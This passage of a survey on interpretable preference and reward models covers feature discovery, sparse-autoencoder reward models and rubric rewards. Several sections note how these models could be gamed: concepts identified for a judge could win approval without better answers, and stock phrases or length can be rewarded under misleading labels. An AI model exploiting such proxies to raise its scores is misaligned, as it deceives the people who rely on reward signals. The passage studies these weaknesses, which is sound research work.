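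The wording probably comes from how GPT-4o proposes candidates. The five comparison texts answer different prompts, so the most obvious differences are often in subject. If one of the five praises olive oil, GPT-4o can distinguish the selected response by the fact that it doesn't. Because the prompt forbids mentioning the other texts, the candidate becomes a statement that the response "lacks" praise of olive oil. That is true of nearly every response in the dataset, so the candidate easily passes the 5% rule. The same comparison probably explains "longer" and "more detailed", which appear without the texts they were relative to.

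The reconstruction objective then cannot distinguish the two kinds. Length, structure and point of view affect words throughout a response, so broad features lower perplexity a little for many texts. A narrow feature can achieve a similar overall reduction by making a few texts much more predictable, as in the cooking example. A "lacks" feature may work indirectly. Telling Llama that a response lacks detailed descriptions of anything suggests that the response is short and plain, and the mention of olive oil may contribute nothing. Chance also plays some part, because the researchers searched hundreds of candidates and measured their benefit on the same 1,000 responses used to generate them.

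Neither list has a feature for factual correctness or overall helpfulness; the closest in the HH-RLHF list is "implies a misunderstanding". The objective also explains this gap, because a false statement can be as predictable as a true one. Clustering also left near-duplicates, such as "is longer and more comprehensive" and "is longer and more detailed" in the HH-RLHF list. Even so, 50 discovered features predict preferences about as accurately as Go and colleagues' 14.

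### Testing principles against the labels

Bravansky and colleagues took their clustering and batch-marking steps from an earlier method that uses preference labels throughout. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, set out to reverse constitutional AI, a training technique in which a language model judges responses according to a written list of principles, the constitution. They start from the judgements and look for the constitution c that best reproduces them:

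maximise agreement(original labels, labels a language model gives when following c), with at most n principles in c

Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads one pair of responses with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Two different prompts add variety.
2. K-means groups similar principles.
3. One principle from each group goes forward, chosen at random.
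4. The language model applies each principle to every pair and votes for the first response, the second, or "not relevant". The researchers count how often the votes match the labels.
5. They discard principles that do more harm than good or that apply to less than 10% of pairs. They rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keep the top n.

The result is a set of instructions for a language-model judge, with no fitted weights. Findeis and colleagues suggest adding a regression like that of Go and colleagues as a promising extension.

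Testing the method on ordinary preferences is difficult because a language model's judgments already match them without a constitution. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons each annotated by four people, GPT-4o did only about as well with a constitution as with a standard judging prompt. The researchers therefore also reversed every label, so that the worse response counted as preferred. Constitutions generated from 65 reversed pairs gave 66% agreement with the reversed labels on 65 new pairs, compared with 27% for the standard prompt. With 324 pairs for generating constitutions and 324 for testing, the figures were 61% and 34%.

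The method clearly extracted something from the labels, since GPT-4o followed principles contrary to its training. But the task was simple enough that a single instruction to prefer the worse response could in principle have beaten the constitution, because inverting the answers of a judge that agrees with 27% of reversed labels would give 73% agreement. The constitutions also required a capable model. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same principles, although models from Anthropic's Claude family could use them with some loss in performance.

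A test on HH-RLHF is closer to practical use. The procedure generated separate constitutions for helpfulness and harmlessness from 100 labelled pairs of each type. GPT-4o-mini then used them to label 1,000 new pairs of each type, and did better on both than with the standard prompt. The harmlessness constitutions included principles against promoting illegal acts, while the helpfulness ones often concerned tone and engagement with the user.

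Removing the testing and filtering steps, which compare candidate principles with the labels, hurt performance the most. Without them, the constitutions for reversed labels did no better than guessing. Removing the steps that merge duplicates had mixed effects and sometimes helped, perhaps because repeating a principle strengthens it when the model tends not to follow it.

### Concepts across several kinds of text

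People may want different things from a recipe and from legal advice. *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, 2025) presents a method, released as PrefExplain, for explaining preferences that can vary by domain. The paper covers eight domains: five groups of Reddit forums, software questions from Stack Overflow, a safety dataset called PKU, and UltraFeedback, a general dataset with labels from GPT-4. Each domain has 800 comparisons, half for finding features (called "concepts" in the paper) and half for fitting and testing the preference model.

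Calderon and colleagues give Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, five labelled comparisons at a time and ask it to propose ten concepts that might explain the choices. The comparisons in a batch often share a subject or a task, which encourages concepts that apply to more than a single text. In early trials the model kept proposing the same generic concepts, such as helpfulness, so half the prompts ask for concepts outside a fixed list of ten common ones. After 300 batches per domain and a check for duplicates, 624 concepts remained. Calderon and colleagues treat the 75 that appeared in at least half the domains as shared.

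Gemini assigns each concept a value in one of two ways. In the first, it compares the two responses on the concept and returns 1, −1 or 0. It does this in both orders, and inconsistent answers count as 0. In the second, it rates each response separately from 1 to 7, and the value is the difference between the two ratings. Concepts that Gemini judges irrelevant to a prompt get 0.

The concept values go into a logistic regression in which each coefficient has two parts:

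coefficient in domain d = b + s_d

Here b is the same everywhere and s_d is an adjustment for one domain. If clarity had a b of 0.3 and an adjustment of −0.1 for recipes, its coefficient for recipes would be 0.2. For a concept found in only a few domains, b is fixed at zero. The fitting procedure minimises

Σ over domains [loss(b + s_d) + α × loss(b)] + λ₁ × |b| + λ₂ × Σ |s_d|

where "loss" is the usual logistic penalty for wrong predictions and the vertical bars stand for the sum of absolute values. The term with α makes the shared coefficients predict well by themselves, so that the model can handle a domain it was not fitted on. The last two terms push many coefficients to exactly zero, which keeps the explanation short.

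The table gives average pairwise accuracy on human preferences across the eight domains.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Concepts, each response rated separately | 66.0% |
| Concepts, responses compared directly | 65.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, eight prompts with ten examples each, majority vote | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the same data | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 64.0% |
| Skywork 8B, a publicly available reward model | 58.3% |

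(The paper's main text swaps the first two figures.) The concept model therefore matched a black-box model fine-tuned on the same few thousand comparisons. When Calderon and colleagues held out a whole domain, accuracy fell to about 63%.

The same concepts predicted the choices of language-model judges much better, with around 80% accuracy. People's choices are noisier, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that a language model both proposed the concepts and supplied their values, which probably resemble another language model's judgements more than a person's. Six human annotators who checked a sample of Gemini's concept judgements agreed only weakly with one another (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.27). Gemini's agreement with their majority was slightly higher, at 0.33, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a person here, but the concept values it estimates are loosely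 defined.

In a further experiment, the researchers took the four concepts with the largest coefficients for a given judge and told another model to consider them when writing. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, GPT-4o-mini's guided responses had a win rate of 85.9% against its ordinary ones, compared with 65.1% when the four concepts were random. The coefficients had therefore identified concepts that influenced the judge. These concepts would be equally useful to someone who wanted to win the judge's approval without writing better answers.

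### What the labels add and what they let in

None of the three papers runs the other two methods on its own data, so the evidence for or against using labels during discovery is indirect. The main argument for using labels is that they help filter out irrelevant features. Findeis and colleagues' testing step would almost certainly discard a principle about olive oil, because it would apply to too few pairs and its votes would match the labels no better than chance. Bravansky and colleagues' selection step has no such test, and it may also miss serious faults because it draws only on preferred responses. A fault that annotators nearly always reject will be rare in those responses and can fall below the 5% threshold.

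Findeis and colleagues tested which annotator biases a search guided by labels can pick up. They used GPT-4o-mini to check principles that might reflect such biases against more than 13,000 comparisons from three datasets. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, a principle favouring the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97% of pairs and agreed with 57.1% of their labels. On AlpacaEval, a principle favouring numbered lists applied to only 12% of pairs but agreed with 73.4% of their labels. Principles favouring verbose or redundant answers appeared in three of six constitutions generated from AlpacaEval's original, unreversed labels.

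A model asked which of two responses is more "overly lengthy" may simply pick the longer one, so the figure for that principle may show only that people chose longer answers, perhaps for their content. Findeis and colleagues stress that several different constitutions can fit the same labels equally well, and that a good fit does not reveal why annotators chose as they did. Small samples also produce false discoveries. With 65 training pairs, a principle that applies to a tenth of them is tested on only six or seven, and a principle with no predictive value would get at least six out of seven right about 6% of the time. Calderon and colleagues reduce this risk by fitting coefficients on comparisons not used for discovery.

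A biased principle is at least visible, and someone can delete it. Discovering features without the preference labels gives only limited protection against annotator bias, because the labels still set the coefficients afterwards. If "is longer and more detailed" is on the list, the regression will weight length as heavily as the annotators did. Unsupervised selection blocks a bias only when it happens to produce no feature for that bias.

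Using labels during discovery doesn't guarantee that a preference model will give weight to the right concepts either. Calderon and colleagues' method found the concepts of accuracy and factuality, and both ranked among the most important for GPT-4o's choices, but the model of human preferences gave them no weight. The researchers suggest that Reddit readers reward answers that sound expert and often cannot check them. A designer who cares about truth would have to set the weights for these concepts by hand, which is possible only because the method found them.

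Labels may also matter less for proposing features than for choosing among them. In a preliminary experiment, Calderon and colleagues replaced the human labels in the discovery prompts with the choices of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the vast majority of the concepts stayed the same. They suspect that the model's proposals depend mainly on the content of the responses and little on which one won. If so, much of the benefit of their discovery step comes from showing the model two answers to the same question, which requires no labels. Bravansky and colleagues' procedure could include that comparison and remain unsupervised, and it would then be less likely to propose features specific to one topic, such as olive oil.

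## Finding features in numerical representations of text

The methods described so far start with a feature stated in words. Another approach starts with the lists of numbers that a neural network computes for many responses, finds recurring patterns in them, and then describes those patterns in words. This can reveal features that neither researchers nor language models had proposed. It also adds a source of error, because a description may not fit its pattern.

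### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers call such a list of numbers a vector. It is usually dense, meaning nearly all of its numbers are nonzero, and no single number has a clear meaning. A concept such as politeness is more likely to correspond to a direction, a particular mixture of many of the numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a set of directions and rewrites each vector as a sum of a few of them.

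Each direction belongs to one unit of the SAE. An encoder computes how strongly each unit responds to the vector (its activation) and sets all but the K largest activations to zero. A decoder then multiplies each remaining activation by its unit's direction and adds up the results:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the original vector, z is the list of activations, b is a learned offset, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The columns of W_dec are the directions. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

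Suppose that vectors have two numbers, and an SAE has three units with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Only one unit may be active at a time. A response has the vector (3.1, 3.9). If the encoder uses the same directions and there is no offset, the activations are 3.1, 3.9 and 0.6 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 4.98. The third activation is the largest, so only that unit stays active, and the decoder returns 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98), with a squared error of 0.02. The second unit alone would have returned (0, 3.9), with a squared error of 9.6. If responses with recipes tend to have vectors close to the third unit's direction, that unit will be active for them, and its activation can represent "contains a recipe".

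The limit on active units makes the third direction worth learning, because without the limit the first two units could reproduce every vector exactly. Under the limit, the SAE reconstructs the vectors best when its units represent directions that many texts share. But a shared direction need not match a concept that a person would recognise, because the training objective measures only how accurate the reconstruction is.

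To name a unit, researchers collect texts that activate it strongly and ask a language model what they have in common.

### Describing the differences between two responses

Movva and colleagues applied this technique to preference data in a method called WIMHF, after the initials of their paper's title. They released it in October 2025 and published a version with further checks at ICLR 2026. An OpenAI model converts each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers. The researchers subtract one response's embedding from the other's and train an SAE on the differences. Its units therefore describe how the two responses differ, while traits they share, such as using emojis, mostly cancel out.

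Each of the study's seven datasets has its own SAE with 32 units, about four of which are active for a typical pair. This limit of four is an average over a batch, so a pair that differs in many ways can have more active units. SAEs for studying language models often have tens of thousands of units, but Movva and colleagues found that far fewer were enough here, and that larger SAEs produced more near-duplicates without predicting preferences any better. They also trained the first eight units to reconstruct the vectors without the others, which encourages a mixture of broad and specific features.

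A positive activation means that response A has more of the feature, a negative activation means that response B does, and zero means that the feature does not distinguish them. A standard SAE, which allows only positive activations, learned redundant pairs of units, one for a concept's presence in A and another for its presence in B.

GPT-5 writes five candidate descriptions of each unit, each based on a different sample of five pairs from the top 5% of the unit's values. GPT-5-mini then tests every candidate on 300 other pairs for which the unit is active, returning +1 if the description fits response A better, −1 if it fits B better and 0 if it fits neither. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these scores and the unit's activations. The researchers keep the candidate with the highest fidelity, and discard the unit if that correlation is not statistically significant. This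 leaves between 16 and 31 of the 32 units, depending on the dataset.

The preference labels enter only at the next step, a logistic regression for each surviving unit:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here σ is the logistic function, z is the unit's activation and ℓ is the difference in word count. With ℓ included, β measures how the feature relates to the choice between responses of equal length. Without ℓ, features that mostly reflect length would appear among the strongest. The researchers also convert each result into a change in predicted win rate. In data from Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered the predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, and headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14.

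WIMHF is better suited to explaining a dataset than to selecting responses. The compositional preference model of Go and colleagues scores each response individually, whereas WIMHF's units are defined only for a pair. Encoding two responses separately and subtracting the results would not give the same activations, because the encoder keeps only the largest values. Choosing the best of 16 drafts would therefore require comparing them with one another or with a fixed reference response.

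### How much of the preference signal the units retain

To test the units together, Movva and colleagues used all of them in one regression and compared it with two less readable models: a logistic regression on the full difference between the embeddings, and a standard preference model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B. They treated the preference model as an estimate of the best achievable result. The table gives the AUC for the five datasets in the main analysis. One of these, Community Alignment, contains responses that one language model wrote to reflect diverse values. Another, PRISM, contains conversations with 21 models, often about contested subjects such as abortion and religion.

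| Dataset | Fine-tuned model | Full embeddings | SAE units | Share of fine-tuned model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Reddit (SHP) | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

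The units retained 67% of the fine-tuned model's gain over chance and 84% of the full embeddings' gain. Both figures are averages of the percentages for each dataset. Dividing the average gains instead would give 65% and 85%.

Results varied widely around these averages. On Chatbot Arena, the units nearly matched the fine-tuned model, though that model was weaker there than on any other dataset. On HH-RLHF, they did little better than chance. Most of the gap on HH-RLHF was already present with the full embeddings, which reached an AUC of only 0.647. One reason may be that the embeddings represent the responses without the prompt. Adding terms for the interaction between prompt and response raised the embeddings' AUC to 0.674, which still left most of the gap.

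Another likely reason is that embeddings represent a text's topic and style much better than its truth. Movva and colleagues expected this problem and removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, from all the datasets. Their results therefore provide little evidence about preferences that depend on correctness. Researchers can at least ask a prompted scorer whether a reply is factually correct, although it may answer wrongly.

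Movva and colleagues also compared WIMHF's features with principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. They took the top ten from each method on each of five datasets and put them into regressions that controlled for length. Of WIMHF's 50 features, 43 were significant predictors of preference, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. When both sets were in the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21. The principles did better on the PKU safety data, where eight were significant, compared with four of WIMHF's features.

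These counts favour a method whose features overlap little, and a significant feature may still have a small effect. They do not measure how accurately each method predicts preferences. The features themselves are more informative. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to find broad principles, such as answering the question with specifics. It missed two preferences of Chatbot Arena users that WIMHF found, one for Markdown formatting and one for unsafe answers over refusals. Each method found significant features that the other missed, so a developer studying a new dataset could reasonably use both.

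### Putting the autoencoder inside a reward model

An SAE can also be applied to a language model's hidden states, the vectors the model computes for each token at each layer. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built SARM, a reward model that uses an SAE this way and scores one response at a time.

Zhang and colleagues first trained an SAE on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model as it read 50 million sequences of web text. They used only the last token of each sentence, where they expected the hidden state to summarise the sentence instead of representing one word, whereas most SAEs for language models learn from every token. The SAE has 16 times as many units as the hidden state has numbers, which gives 65,536 units for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Of these, 192 can be active at once.

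They then discarded the upper half of the language model and attached the encoder to what remained. The score depends on the hidden state at the final token of the response:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + ... + w_M z_M

where z is a unit's activation and w its weight. The researchers trained the weights on Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a public preference dataset, using the Bradley–Terry loss. They kept the encoder fixed during this training but let the layers below it change.

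They tested SARM on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, relevance and questions with several equally good answers. The largest SARM scored higher than every model they compared it with.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| SARM, from the 8B Llama model | 4.3 | 73.6 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27 | 72.5 |
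| GPT-4.1 | not public | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B-SFT | 70 | 72.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.5 | 71.8 |
| SARM with an SAE trained on every token | 4.3 | 71.5 |
| SARM with a randomly initialised encoder | 4.3 | 68.4 |
| SARM, from the 3B Llama model | 2.7 | 64.2 |

The most comparable model is Skywork-Llama-8B, which comes from the team that built SARM's preference dataset. SARM scored 1.8 points higher, and about two thirds of that lead came from the questions with several good answers. SARM did slightly worse on factuality and safety. The other published models differ from SARM in so many ways that their scores are weak evidence about the SAE. The version of SARM with a random encoder is a better test, and its score of 68.4 suggests that the directions learned from web text helped.

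SARM achieves this accuracy with a more complex model. Explaining a single SARM score could involve up to 192 active units, compared with 14 features in the model of Go and colleagues. Having so few coefficients may also protect their model from fitting accidental patterns. SARM lacks this protection because billions of parameters below its encoder can adapt to the preference data.

### Using selected directions with little training data

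In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) aimed to build a reward model that developers could train cheaply from about 1,000 comparisons. They left the language model unchanged and used SAEs that other researchers had released. Their main experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

SparseRM uses the preference labels to choose units. It calculates the difference between how often each unit is active in preferred responses and in rejected ones. A unit active in 30% of preferred responses and 10% of rejected ones has a difference of 0.2. SparseRM selects the 128 units with the largest differences in favour of preferred responses and the 128 with the largest in favour of rejected ones.

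They project the hidden state onto the direction of each of those units, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products, and use the results as features instead of the units' activations. The 256 results go into a small neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units, which returns the score. Only this network needs training, and it has less than 1% as many trainable parameters as the fine-tuned alternatives. Running the reward model still requires running the language model to obtain the hidden state.

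The training data came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Red-Teaming. The baselines were a standard reward model, a variant designed to generalise better, and two models that write out their judgements, JudgeLM and GRAM. All four were fine-tuned on the same small datasets. With the larger Gemma model, SparseRM had the highest accuracy on TruthfulQA and beat most of the baselines on the other two datasets.

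A more revealing experiment changed the input to the small network while keeping the language model the same.

| Input to the small network | PKU-SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of the selected units | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Projections onto the selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| The full hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

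In SparseRM, random directions did almost as well as the selected ones. A few hundred random projections can preserve much of the information in a vector, and a small network can learn to predict the preference from them. SparseRM's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its selected directions correspond to meaningful features. SAE activations, the part researchers normally describe in words, did worse than the selected projections on all three datasets.

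Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions are more useful when the data changes. They had a language model write its own pairs of good and bad answers, used a reward model to discard pairs that seemed to be the wrong way round, and trained the language model on the rest. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the trained model preferred the safer response in 79.9% of test pairs with SparseRM as the filter, 78.7% with a reward model that used the full hidden state, and 78.1% with no filtering. The other two datasets showed gains in the same direction. But with 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of each figure is about 1.3 points, so SparseRM's advantage over the full hidden state could be due to chance.

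SparseRM is also harder to interpret than its use of an SAE might suggest. A projection is usually nonzero even when the unit is inactive, so a description of what activates the unit may not describe the projection. The small network can also combine the 256 values in complicated ways, so each feature lacks the single coefficient it would have in SARM or the compositional preference model.

### Learning several reward heads instead of a dictionary

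All three SAE methods get their directions from an objective unrelated to preferences. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* that such directions may not be relevant to what people prefer, and that their weights are usually the same for every prompt. They instead learn the parts of the model directly from preference data. The objection about relevance is weaker against SparseRM, which uses the labels to select its units.

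It is a mixture of experts, which here means several reward heads that share one frozen language model. Each head is a linear function that gives the response a score. A small network called the router reads the prompt and decides how much each head counts:

score = π₁(x)r₁(x, y) + ... + π_K(x)r_K(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the response, r is a head's score and π is its share of the total weight. Earlier models had this structure too, but the heads tended to behave alike and the router gave them nearly equal weight. Wang and colleagues added three penalties during training. One pushes the router to rely on few heads for any one prompt. Another pushes it to use all the heads about equally over many prompts. The last penalises heads whose score differences are correlated.

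They trained five heads on SHP without giving the model the name of the forum each post came from. They then grouped the forums into four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) and checked whether the heads had specialised in them.

| Model | Accuracy | Correlation between heads | Purity | Advantage in own category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 70.7% | – | – | – |
| Ordinary mixture | 72.9% | 0.59 | 60.8% | −0.4 points |
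| Sparse mixture | 70.2% | 0.01 | 84.8% | 5.6 points |

Purity is the share of a head's 50 most strongly routed examples that belong to its main category. The last column compares a head's accuracy in that category with the average for all the heads. The penalties clearly produced more specialised heads, but they made the model 2.7 points less accurate than the ordinary mixture and slightly less accurate than a single head. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the router, which often failed to choose the best head for academic and professional questions.

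The benefit appeared when they adapted the model to new preferences by adjusting only the router, which has distinct options to combine when the heads are specialised. With 50 examples, the sparse mixture improved by 25.8 points on RPR, a personalisation test, while the same architecture without the penalties improved by 9.6.

Wang and colleagues compared their approach with SARM and WIMHF on real-world preference data, but left these two SAE methods out of their human evaluation because the explanations take different forms. An SAE unit's description names a property of a response, such as "refuses the request". A head's description identifies where the head is used, such as on questions about cooking, but not what makes a cooking answer good. The criteria for a good answer are in the head's weights on the hidden state, which are as hard to interpret as those of a standard preference model.

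### Whether the descriptions fit the units

An explanation based on a unit is only as accurate as the unit's description. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a short phrase will rarely capture everything that activates a unit, and their fidelity test is meant to remove the worst cases. The test is lenient, however. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 units, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, which accounts for only 3% of the variation in a unit's activations.

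The average correlation was 0.33, which corresponds to 11% of the variation. Even a perfect description would score below 1, because GPT-5-mini gives only three possible answers and sometimes makes mistakes. The SAE did better than simpler ways of finding directions. On average, 19.6 of its 32 units passed the test, compared with 12.7 for the individual embedding numbers that varied most and 4.9 for principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation in data.

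A unit's description can leave out much of what the unit responds to. In the published list for the Reddit data, a unit described as "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raises the predicted win rate by 29 points, while one described as "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lowers it by 10. A reader could not predict these opposite effects from the descriptions alone. The two units must respond to different things, and controlling for length makes the effect of a feature such as detail harder to interpret. Movva and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of activations.

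They also checked the units against the sentence or two that some Community Alignment annotators wrote to explain their choices. The SAE had no access to these explanations. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active units, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive units. The difference is good evidence that active units often concern something the annotator noticed. The test didn't account for direction, though, so an explanation that praised a discussion of AI would match a unit described as "does not discuss AI". The high rate for inactive units also shows that many descriptions are broad enough to match by accident.

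Three outside machine-learning researchers reviewed 47 features that predicted preferences. By majority, they rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful for understanding what people prefer. They were asked whether each description was clear and easy to apply to a response, so their ratings don't show whether the descriptions match the units they name.

SARM's published examples also suggest that the labels may not describe what the units detect. GPT-4o described one positively weighted unit as relating to communication, privacy and ethical considerations, but the first text listed for it is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Another unit supposedly represents calculations and programming, but two of its three example texts end with a boxed final answer, so it may partly be detecting the format of a mathematics solution. A third unit, for derogatory and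 offensive content, is active on a mild joke about tourists in a bar.

A unit that detects a superficial feature, such as a polite ending, may still reflect a real association with winning. WIMHF found that a generic closing question such as "Anything else?" raised a response's predicted win rate in HH-RLHF by 8 points. But a label such as "ethical considerations" can make a reward for stock phrases look like a reward for ethics.

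Zhang and colleagues respond with a causal test. They found the unit most closely associated with safe responses in one benchmark, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored responses from RewardBench 2. Scores rose for good responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for all the others, including bad responses to the same prompts. Changing a unit's weight necessarily changes the score of any response on which the unit is active, so the test shows that this unit was active mainly on good responses to safety prompts. This supports the description of one unit, chosen for its link with safety, but the thousands of others remain untested.

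Wang and colleagues likewise report that changing the routing weights altered their model's preferences in the expected ways. Movva and colleagues did not directly test whether WIMHF's features cause people's choices, and they describe the features as correlates. For example, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered the predicted win rate in Community Alignment by 34 points, but the pairs suggest that annotators disliked the subject where it was irrelevant, as in advice on what to wear to a formal event. They point out that a reward model can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal, so finding one is still useful. They did show that relabelling pairs with high values on the refusal unit made a reward model trained on the data safer, which suggests that this unit's description is accurate at high activations.

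Even a perfect description of a unit would explain only the last step of the calculation, because the neural network that supplies the feature values remains opaque, as it does with a prompted scorer. In SARM, preference training also changes the layers beneath the encoder. Zhang and colleagues write their descriptions after this training, so the descriptions are not out of date. But training could still teach those layers to activate a unit with a large positive weight in response to some accidental pattern, and the weight would look the same.

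## Writing or generating separate criteria for each prompt

Most of the models described so far apply the same features, with the same coefficients, to every prompt. This works poorly when a property improves some responses and harms others. A medical question may need several paragraphs of detail, while extra detail usually spoils a joke. "Gives enough detail" covers both cases only if the scorer works out how much is enough. Other requirements are too specific for any general list. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of planning a walking tour for elderly people, which should include rest breaks and accessible routes even if the user doesn't mention them.

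One remedy is a prompt-specific rubric, a list of criteria written for a single prompt, each with a weight.

### Scoring a response against a rubric

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use a typical scoring rule. A language model, the grader, marks each criterion as met (g = 1) or not met (g = 0), and the score is

(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + ... + w_d g_d) / (sum of the positive weights)

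where w is a criterion's weight. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. A response that meets every positive criterion and has none of the faults scores 1.

Suppose a user asks how to test whether a reaction gives off carbon dioxide. The first criterion below is from Rezaei and colleagues, and the rest of the example is invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
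| Mentions limewater turning milky | 9 | Met | Met |
| Explains how to bubble the gas through the limewater | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Is no longer than 100 words | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Claims that the gas relights a glowing splint (the test for oxygen) | −6 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 13/15 = 0.87 | 5/15 = 0.33 |

This is a weighted sum, like the compositional preference model, but logistic regression can't fit the weights in the same way. A criterion about limewater may appear in only one rubric, with no other comparisons to estimate its effect from, so a person or a language model has to assign its weight.

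### Human-written rubrics against generated ones

Rezaei and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, tested whether it matters who writes the rubric. They used two prompt sets with human-written rubrics. The generalist set has 1,500 training prompts with about 10 criteria each, and the expert set has 1,864 training prompts in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics with about 18 criteria each. They had OpenAI's o3-mini write a second rubric for every prompt.

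The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, GPT-4.1-mini graded them against the rubric, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. In another baseline, o3-mini gave each response a single rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

The tables also include four attempts to improve human rubrics by adding criteria. "Rubric score" is the average score on held-out prompts with human-written rubrics. "Win rate" is how often Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the trained model's response to the original model's in both presentation orders.

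Models trained on the generalist set:

| Training signal | Rubric score | Win rate | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 39.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Single rating | 58.8 | 51.3 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Generated rubrics | 58.8 | 52.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Human rubrics | 61.0 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human, plus fixed general criteria | 59.4 | 59.1 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
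| Human, plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 64.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Human, plus comparisons with the original model | 62.7 | 67.6 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Human, plus comparisons with the previous step | 63.2 | 68.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Models trained on the expert set, with accuracy on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics):

| Training signal | Rubric score | Win rate | GPQA-Diamond | GSM8K |
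|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 79.2 |
| Single rating | 36.7 | 44.0 | 34.5 | 79.1 |
| Generated rubrics | 37.1 | 46.4 | 36.6 | 79.2 |
| Human rubrics | 39.2 | 51.8 | 36.2 | 79.9 |
| Human, plus fixed general criteria | 39.7 | 53.3 | 36.6 | 80.1 |
| Human, plus criteria from single responses | 40.9 | 57.1 | 33.6 | 78.3 |
| Human, plus comparisons with the original model | 41.4 | 61.0 | 37.6 | 80.0 |
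| Human, plus comparisons with the previous step | 41.5 | 56.5 | 38.1 | 80.5 |

The model trained on human rubrics scored higher than the one trained on generated rubrics on seven of the nine measures, and Rezaei and colleagues describe the advantage as often significant. It was largest in the generalist win rate, at 9.4 points. The rubric scores are a less neutral test, because the held-out rubrics follow the same conventions as the human rubrics used in training. On AlpacaEval, the model's 6.9-point lead disappears after controlling for length, so it may have won partly by writing longer responses.

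The generated rubrics were also at a disadvantage on the expert set because the instructions to o3-mini allowed only positive weights, while the experts could subtract points for errors. For example, one expert rubric for a chemical synthesis takes off 10 points if the response names a molecule that cannot exist. But the human generalist rubrics also used only positive weights, and their advantage in win rate was larger, so the lack of penalties is unlikely to be the main explanation.

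On the generalist set, the generated rubrics did little better than the single rating. Splitting a judgement into criteria did little by itself to help, as in Go and colleagues' experiment with one feature.

### Adding criteria during training

The last two rows of each table show Rezaei and colleagues' method. At each training step, o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses to a prompt. One response in each pair comes from the current model, and the other comes from either the original model or the previous step's model. o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with positive weights. About eight new criteria remain after duplicates are merged, and the grader uses them along with the human-written ones.

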